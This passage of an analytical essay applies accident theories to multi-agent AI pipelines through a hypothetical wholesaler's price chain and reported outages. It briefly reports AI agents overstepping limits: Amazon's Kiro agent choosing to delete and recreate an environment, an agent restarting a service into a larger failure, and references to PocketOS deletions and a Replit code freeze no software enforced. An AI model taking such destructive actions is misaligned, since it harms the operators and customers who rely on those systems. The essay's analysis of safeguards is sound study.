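| Parallel tool calls | Lookups of 2, 3 and 5 seconds take 5 seconds together instead of 10 | The chance to stop after a bad first result |
| Acting on a predicted result | The 6 seconds that a check takes | The pause in which the check could stop the next step |
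| A timeout of 10 seconds instead of 60 | 50 seconds whenever a service is down | Time for a slow service to answer |
| Automatic retries | An employee's time restarting failed requests | Spare capacity at the service that is failing |
| Checking one price change in five | 80 percent of the cost of checking | Most of the chances to catch an error |
| A single model supplier | A volume discount and the work of maintaining a second set of instructions | Another route during an outage |

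Parallel calls are usually harmless if the tools only read information. But if the wholesaler updates the web shop and sends the emails at the same time, an error from the shop arrives too late to stop the emails.

Acting on a predicted result means starting the next step on the assumption that the current one will succeed. If the check passes 95 percent of price changes, drafting the customer emails early makes sense, because the harness can delete a draft when the check fails. Publishing the price early, however, would leave the shop unprotected against a bad price while the check runs.

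A short timeout makes the harness treat a slow service as a dead one. If a supplier's ordering system takes 12 seconds to respond on a busy morning, every request would exceed a 10-second limit. The system may still finish a request after the harness stops waiting, and a retry could then duplicate the order, as with the lost replies in UndoBench.

A verifier that checks every price change and catches 80 percent of errors will miss 10 of 50 wrong prices. If a smaller budget lets it check only a fifth of the changes, chosen at random, it will catch only 16 percent of errors and miss 42 of the 50. Choosing the changes by risk would catch more.

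A second model supplier helps in an outage only if the wholesaler occasionally runs real notices through that supplier's model, because instructions written for one model may not work well with another.

### How three attempts become 81

Retries are useful when a failure is brief. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, one retry reduces the failure rate to 0.25 percent. Retries become dangerous when several layers of software each retry without coordination.

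Suppose the wholesaler looks up a price in a supplier's ordering system, which is down. Each of four layers makes up to three attempts:

1. The network library sends the request 3 times.
2. The lookup tool runs the library 3 times, which makes 9 requests.
3. The agent calls the tool 3 times, which makes 27.
4. The harness restarts the agent's step until it has run 3 times, which makes 81.

Forty lookups would send 3,240 requests. If each attempt times out after 10 seconds, a single lookup takes 13.5 minutes to fail, so the short timeout doesn't save much time either.

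Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the problem. A lookup stops at the first success, so it needs an average of two requests if half fail at random and about ten if 90 percent fail. Only a complete outage produces all 81, so the supplier's system receives the most traffic when it is least able to handle it. The traffic can then delay its recovery, much as repeated lease renewals did in the AWS outage of October 2025. This is a small example of interactive complexity, because nobody planned the 81 requests and each layer follows a sensible rule.

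Letting only one layer retry would bring the total back to three. Waiting longer after each failure, by a partly random amount, would also keep the agents from all retrying at the same moment.

Agents can cause similar surges when they try to fix a problem. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Sayali Patil, who has built automation systems at Cisco and Splunk, describes an agent that restarted a slow service. The agent had no information that other services were handling peak traffic, that 87 percent of the shared connections were already in use, or that a database was rebuilding an index. After the restart, a rush of requests hit the recovering service and turned the slowdown into a much larger failure. Patil names no company and gives no figures for the damage, so the example shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

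### The Amazon outages

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, had an outage in December 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, anonymous employees told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon blamed user error in the form of a role with the wrong access permissions. It said the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it.

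Both explanations could be true. Kiro may have chosen the deletion while the permissions allowed it, as they did at PocketOS. Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

The larger outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

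Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. The wiki had much the same role as the out-of-date notice in the price chain.

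Internal documents obtained by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV give figures for two of the outages:

| Date | What happened | Reported cause | Lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Wrong delivery times at checkout | Partly Amazon's AI assistant, Q | 120,000 |
| 5 March | A further outage of the shopping site | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process | 6.3 million |

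If these figures are right, the outage linked to a skipped approval lost more than fifty times as many orders as the one linked to AI. The approval process was a buffer, and bypassing it resembles the drift Rasmussen described. But the reports don't explain why someone bypassed it, and time pressure may have played no part.

Having fewer spare staff may also have mattered. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers link the cuts to a rise in daily incidents, and that Amazon disputes this. A rise in incidents would not by itself show that the cuts were responsible, because a company that changes more code may have more incidents however many people it employs.

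Accounts of the new review rules also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that Amazon told the publication this was inaccurate. The internal documents instead describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, under which engineers must have two people review each change, document it in an approval tool and pass automated checks. If the reset covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped to write it, Amazon may have tightened its reviews without creating a special rule for AI.

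Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site, called the aim "controlled friction", a fair description of deliberately restoring slack. He also promised more lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on agents. These matter because the reset was temporary, and the pressure to release changes quickly would remain after day 90. The reset had just begun when these reports appeared, so they can't show whether it reduced outages.

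### Does putting slack back help?

A circuit breaker is a program that stops sending requests to a service after repeated failures, waits, and then sends a single request to check whether the service has recovered. Suppose the wholesaler's breaker stops requests after five failures and tries again once a minute. During a half-hour outage at the supplier, the wholesaler would send about 35 requests instead of 3,240. For this to work, all the agents have to share the breaker, and it has to sit between the last retrying layer and the supplier. The breaker can also cut off a working service, for example if five lookups fail because one product code is misspelled.

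An alarm is a poor substitute for a breaker because it detects a fault without stopping it. *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it* (Heaton, 2026) describes a faulty configuration change on 16 July 2026 that made AWS show some customers estimated bills in the trillions or quadrillions of dollars, though nobody had to pay these amounts. Alarms detected the problem within eight minutes, but they neither stopped the billing program nor alerted the engineers. AWS began to investigate about four and a half hours later, after customers complained, and the wrong estimates kept appearing for nearly 34 hours. A breaker connected to the same alarms could have stopped them within minutes.

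A spending limit stops a project automatically when its costs reach a set amount. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project that used Claude to match author records with products in Amazon's store. The project cost $1.8 million, 860 percent over budget, and failed. The overspending went unnoticed for five months. Those figures imply a budget of about $190,000, so a limit at twice the budget would have stopped the project at about $375,000, after little more than a month if spending was steady.

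But a hard limit can stop a task halfway. If the wholesaler's agents run out of money after updating 20 of a supplier's 40 prices, customers see a mix of old and new prices. The harness should therefore refuse new notices as the limit approaches and reserve enough money to finish and check those already under way.

Staged release limits the reach of a fault even if nobody has noticed it. When the $3 price went to 400 customers, 15 ordered glasses. If the company had first written to 20 customers, it could have expected about one order. The rest of the benefit depends on someone noticing the mistake before the next stage, and a small mistake, such as a $38 price for a $36 box, may cause no complaints among 20 customers or among 400.

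Some faults also appear only under unusual conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. It ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred and caused a major outage in November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. A slower release would have revealed the bug only if the same load had occurred during one of the early stages.

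Rasmussen's objection applies to all these measures, because people may use up the new margin as they did the old. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He even suggested that working close to a known boundary might be safer than relying on a large margin that pressure will wear away.

Patil's proposal for infrastructure agents would make part of the boundary visible. It treats spare capacity as a shared budget that the system continually recalculates from four signs: how fast errors are using up the service's monthly allowance, whether response times are rising, how full shared resources are, and whether users are giving up. If 87 percent of connections are in use and two agents each need another 10 percent, either request would fit alone, but both would bring the total to 107 percent. With a shared budget, the second agent would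 have to wait or ask a person. Patil developed the idea from experience and interviews with engineers and reports no trial of it.

### What slack costs

Waiting also costs money, even when it requires no extra tokens or staff. Suppose the wholesaler sells 50 boxes of glasses a day and holds every price change for a day. Delaying a correct increase from $36 to $40 then loses $200 in revenue. A mistaken price of $3, live for a day, would lose $1,650 even if it attracted no extra orders. If the hold catches every such mistake, it saves money overall only when more than about 11 percent of the changes are wrong.

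A hold on changes of more than 30 percent makes more sense, because a larger share of those are likely to be errors. Waiting can also save money, since some AI services charge less for batches of work that don't need an immediate answer. Pressure to cut costs can therefore be a reason to keep slack that pressure for speed would remove.

Customers may also push companies towards slack. *It's time to be right*, an essay by an engineer at AWS, argues that the usefulness of agents will depend less on what they can do than on how often they make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. It calls for benchmarks that measure the severity of failures, since an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts may have done serious damage in the other nine. If buyers choose agents on that basis, a company could gain business by spending more on checks, though a cheap product with rare but serious faults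 might still sell well until its first bad accident.

Queues can also hide a fault. Suppose 60 notices arrive every hour from 9 a.m. but a slow agent handles only 55. Nothing fails and no error message appears, but by 5 p.m. 40 notices are waiting, and a new one has to wait about 44 minutes. If the agent stops altogether, the inbox fills up, and anyone watching the shop would think it was a quiet day for price changes. An alert that goes off when any notice has waited 20 minutes would catch the slowdown at about 1 p.m. and a complete stop in about 20 minutes.

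## Do rival safety theories explain agent failures better?

Even with little slack, the wholesaler might go years without a serious pricing mistake if its employees were good enough at noticing small ones. Perrow doubted that good management could make up for a system's structure in this way. Other safety researchers disagree, and some of their theories explain the known agent failures better than his.

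### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work and rarely had accidents. The organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Their cases included air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

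The aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed that the crews were young and largely inexperienced, half the officers changed every year, and the working environment had to be rebuilt from scratch about every eighteen months, yet the Navy performed very well.

Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), says high-reliability theorists believe that a well-designed and well-managed organisation can compensate for its members' frailties. In such an organisation, leaders put safety first, staff train constantly, and everyone studies near misses as well as accidents. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later advised managers to watch for weak signals and distrust simple explanations. NASA's managers did the opposite before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia by grouping a foam strike during launch with many earlier debris strikes.

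Suppose an employee at the wholesaler notices a box wrongly priced at $3 in the shop before anyone orders it. Most companies would just correct the price, but a highly reliable one would treat the error as a failure and find out why the check had missed it.

The theory also has an answer to Perrow's dilemma that tight coupling needs central control while complexity needs local control. An organisation can follow its hierarchy in routine work and let authority pass to the people with the most relevant knowledge in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that this works because the sailor can only stop a landing, and stopping one is almost always safe when there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing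 have come too close to aircraft taking off from a perpendicular runway.

The wholesaler could copy the carriers by letting any agent hold a price change but not letting any agent publish one alone. Like the rule that holds large price changes, this would delay the correction when the price already in the shop is wrong.

### Skill, luck or slack?

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the main comparison of normal accident theory and high-reliability theory. It examines US nuclear weapons, whose excellent safety record seems to favour high-reliability theory. Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons had got lost and flown into the Russian warning net, and Air Force officers had tampered with missiles to make it possible to launch them without orders.

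Perrow reports that Sagan tested the incidents against both theories and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents because groups within them protected their own interests.

Leveson and colleagues object that the close calls could show either how lucky the country was or how well its defences worked. In more than 60 years, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. But the failure to learn is harder for high-reliability theory to explain away, because learning is one of the main things the theory relies on.

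Perrow also gives a reason to think any clean record may be due to luck. A catastrophe like Bhopal needs a large release of poison, the right wind, people living nearby and no warning, all at once. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential but lacked the other conditions. Similarly, a mistaken $3 price on an out-of-stock product costs the wholesaler nothing, so a company that counted only its losses would never learn that its checks had failed.

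The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common. Leveson and colleagues point out that this method can't show that the shared practices caused the good records. The organisations also had unusual advantages. Their technology was well understood, and air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. A company that runs agents usually has none of these advantages, since nobody fully understands the models, new versions keep arriving, and the company needs sales.

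Peacetime carriers can delay or divert aircraft, which also makes them more loosely coupled than the Berkeley researchers assumed. If so, their record doesn't refute Perrow, because they were never among the complex, tightly coupled systems he considered most dangerous. It may instead show how much good management can achieve when a system has slack.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, attributes accidents to missing or ineffective safety constraints. A safety constraint is a condition the system must always meet, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A system can violate one even when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced electrical noise when they unfolded, as expected. The software took the noise as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still descending.

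In Leveson's approach, a controller, whether a person or a program, needs an accurate model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the process, and they may be most likely where two controllers share one process. The AWS outage fits this description closely, because several Enactors controlled the same records and one acted on an outdated check.

The approach also explains the two agent cases better than Perrow's theory does, because it doesn't need to assume an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. Railway's delay on deletions was a constraint that covered only one route to PocketOS's data. At Replit, the code freeze was a constraint that no software enforced.

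Perrow could reply that a missing constraint is easy to name after an accident. But engineers can often recognise a dangerous state, and write a constraint against it, without knowing what might lead to it. Amazon's engineers could have required that DynamoDB's list of addresses never be empty, even if they had never imagined a delayed Enactor.

But constraints can conflict. If the shop's prices must match the latest notice and a person must approve large changes, the shop can obey both rules only by suspending sales while a correction waits for approval. This makes it safer but less reliable, meaning that it does less of what the company built it to do. Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability theorists for confusing safety with reliability, since a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours.

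Leveson and colleagues also argue that engineers choose the coupling and complexity of each design, so Perrow was wrong to give whole industries a fixed place on his chart. They note that aircraft are near the dangerous corner but have a very low accident rate, while mining is lower on the chart and has always been dangerous. This comparison is only partly fair, because the chart is about system accidents and Perrow attributed most mining accidents to component failures. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous forms of manufacturing that Perrow had placed among the safer systems. But his chart lists chemical plants separately from most manufacturing, and he used them as an example of complexity.

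The two sides are closer on design than they seem. Perrow wrote that most systems become more linear over time if they can, citing the jet engine, which is less complex than the piston engine. He also reported that Canadian reactors were said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. Leveson and colleagues accept that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and it is unclear whether companies will pay for them.

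Emphasising safety early may take less time and money than managers expect. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, it improved both the schedule and the budget. Trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, mainly because it created more rework. These results depend on how well the model estimated that rework.

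### Is the theory too vague to test?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined for anyone to be sure which accidents the theory covers. He also argues that the theory applies to very few accidents and is of little use for policy. Later writers such as Sagan added interest groups and power to the theory, but Hopkins thinks such additions replace it.

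In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling and complexity from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. That would make his chart circular. For example, if he rated air traffic control as loosely coupled because it has few such accidents, its good record can't support the theory.

Two Norwegian accidents analysed in SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* show how hard it is to apply the concepts of coupling and complexity. At Åsta, a train passed a stop signal on a single-track line, with catastrophic results. The railway was tightly coupled, but people had warned of this kind of accident, so it was hardly a system accident. The gas blow-out on the Snorre A oil platform is harder to classify. The people who planned the work did not think it particularly complex. But once the crew lost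 control of the well, they had to work out what was happening from vague signs, and they couldn't bring in more drilling mud by ship because the ship might have ignited the gas. An analyst might have placed the platform on the left (linear) side of Perrow's chart before the accident and on the right (complex) side during it.

Critics object that few accidents fit Perrow's theory, and he replies that he never said many would. He also excluded the Challenger and *Exxon Valdez* disasters, so his definition doesn't cover every large accident. But Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questions even the case that gave rise to the theory. The earlier accident at Davis-Besse and the engineer's memo about it partly support his doubt, because at least part of the sequence was known before Three Mile Island.

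Few researchers have tried to test the theory with numbers. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997. A refinery's available resources, which Wolf treats as an aspect of coupling, were significantly related to its accidental releases of hazardous substances (p = 0.01). This shows that researchers can measure at least part of the theory, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is right, because a shortage of money could also cause releases through poor training or badly enforced constraints. The count of releases also doesn't separate those caused by unexpected combinations of failures from ordinary leaks.

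### Recovering from surprises

Researchers in resilience engineering, including David Woods, Richard Cook and Erik Hollnagel, study how people keep systems working when something unexpected happens. They want to learn from successful recoveries as well as accidents. Examples of such recoveries include the AWS engineers' improvised repair of the expired leases and Crane's work to rebuild PocketOS's bookings from records that nobody had designed as backups.

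Perrow conceded that his theory had neglected how operators and even customers may discover alternative routes that engineers never planned. He wrote that researchers had yet to study these routes properly.

Woods applied these ideas to AI agents in *Risks Out-of-Control*, the slides for a December 2025 talk. Woods uses the AWS outage as a benchmark for failures that spread widely, and warns that an agent can do what would be right according to its understanding of the world when the world has since changed. The checking agent did this when it rejected $36 because its copy of the notice was out of date.

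Much of the evidence in the talk comes from a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automated systems could overrule the crew or hide faults in other automated systems. When one system compensated for another's fault, it could bring the aircraft into an unusual state from which recovery was even harder. Hidden connections could also make supposedly redundant systems fail together. Perrow would have recognised all of this. Woods differs from him mainly in the remedy, which is to help people and agents coordinate:

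- Show people what each agent is about to do next.
- Help them change which agents are active as conditions change.
- Have agents and people adapt before they run out of capacity.
- Interrupt their work in tests to see how well they coordinate and resume.

The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The aviation cases involved conventional automation, and Woods says that displays of agents' next steps exist only as custom examples. One study in the slides found that AI assistance helped with some problems and hurt with others, and that the AI's explanations did not improve joint performance.

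A defender of Perrow would add that people can adapt only if they have time and understand what is happening. Crane could rebuild the bookings over a day, but nobody could have intervened during the nine seconds of the deletion. At Three Mile Island, it took about two hours to understand what was happening.

Leveson also disputes resilience engineers' account of earlier safety work. Hollnagel contrasts an older approach, which he calls Safety-I, with his own Safety-II, which looks at why things go right. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

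### What each theory predicts

Suppose the wholesaler fixes every flaw it knows of in the price chain. The theories then lead to different expectations about what happens next.

| View | Prediction for the pipeline | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Unexpected combinations keep causing failures while coupling and complexity stay the same | Such failures almost disappear without any change in either |
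| High-reliability theory | Failures keep falling if people practise and study near misses | Companies that do this fail as often as those that don't |
| Leveson | Failures fall where software enforces the right constraints, even if the agents still make mistakes | Serious losses continue although the constraints hold |
| Resilience engineering | Surprises continue, but practice in handling them reduces the damage | Practice changes neither the damage nor the recovery time |
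| Hopkins | Few failures count as normal accidents, and analysts disagree about which ones | Independent analysts agree, and the share is large |

These predictions are extrapolations, since most of the theorists were writing about other industries. Several could be true at once. For example, Perrow might be right about how often surprises occur, and Woods about how to limit the damage.

If the pipeline never changed and received only familiar kinds of notice, all the theories should predict fewer failures, because every flaw someone found would stay fixed. The theories differ on pipelines where suppliers, models and the fixes themselves keep creating new combinations, so a fair test has to include such changes.

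Waiting for accidents would take too long. Suppose unexpected combinations cause a failure in 1 run in 10,000, and the wholesaler wants to know whether regular reviews of near misses have halved that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, it would need about 470,000 runs before the reviews began and as many after. At 100 notices a day, each period would last almost 13 years. Many companies would have to pool their logs, including those of uneventful runs.

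An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could build four copies of the price chain, two tightly coupled and two loosely coupled with holds and buffers. In each pair, only one copy's staff would practise handling faults and review near misses. A separate team would then plant combinations of faults that neither the designers nor the staff had seen. The results would favour high-reliability theory if practice helped the tightly coupled copy almost as much as the loosely coupled one, and Perrow if the tightly coupled copies kept failing whether or not their staff had practised.

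The same experiment could test the other views. Researchers could add enforced constraints to half the runs to test Leveson's prediction, and measure recovery time and the reach of each fault to test Woods's. Two analysts who didn't know the results could classify each failure independently, which would show whether Hopkins is right that the concepts are too vague. But the researchers could plant only combinations they had imagined, so they would still need pooled logs to find out how often real surprises occur.

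### Workers that forget

A model does not normally learn from the work it does in a pipeline. If on Monday the reading agent mistakes the price of a case for the price of a box, it has no memory of the mistake on Tuesday unless someone has stored the lesson. The wholesaler could store it in the agent's instructions, in a memory that the harness loads, or as a new rule in the code.

Losing experience between runs is a bigger problem for high-reliability theory than for its rivals, because the theory relies on experience and continuous training. An aircraft carrier replaces half its officers in a year, so the other half can teach the newcomers, but a pipeline in effect replaces all its agents at every run, leaving none to teach the next. Reviewing near misses still helps, but the people who maintain the instructions and stored lessons have to do the learning.

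A stored lesson can reach every copy of an agent at once, which gives agents one advantage over sailors. But a wrong or outdated lesson spreads just as fast and becomes a common-mode connection. For example, the wholesaler might store the note "this supplier quotes prices per case of twelve". If the supplier goes back to quoting per box, the reading agent will divide a $36 box price by twelve and enter $3. The checking agent will approve the price if it has the same note.

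Deferring to expertise is also difficult when all five agents run on the same model, since none has more expertise than the others. But they can still have different information, so the harness could give the most weight to the agent that has read the latest notice. It could also call an employee who knows the supplier.

Forgetting fits Perrow's theory better, because his definition of complexity covers rare interactions that people have forgotten. An agent knows about past interactions in the pipeline only if its input includes them. But Sagan's finding that groups avoid learning in order to protect their interests may apply less to agents, because a harness can record every mistake automatically, though the employees who decide what to do about the records still have interests to protect.

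Leveson's approach depends least on the agents' memory. If the database rejects any price that doesn't match the latest registered notice, it does so whatever the agents remember. The agents' picture of the process also comes from records that the harness supplies, so an engineer can inspect and correct it. People can still forget why a rule exists and remove it to save time.

Resilience engineering has less experience to draw on when agents do the work. An agent might find a way to recover from a fault, but the next run can't use it unless someone saves it. Employees also get less practice because agents handle the routine problems. The experiment with four copies should therefore run once with stored lessons and once without. If reviewing near misses reduced the agents' mistakes only when the lessons were stored, a company that wanted high reliability would have to maintain those lessons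 as carefully as the navy trains an aircraft carrier's crew.
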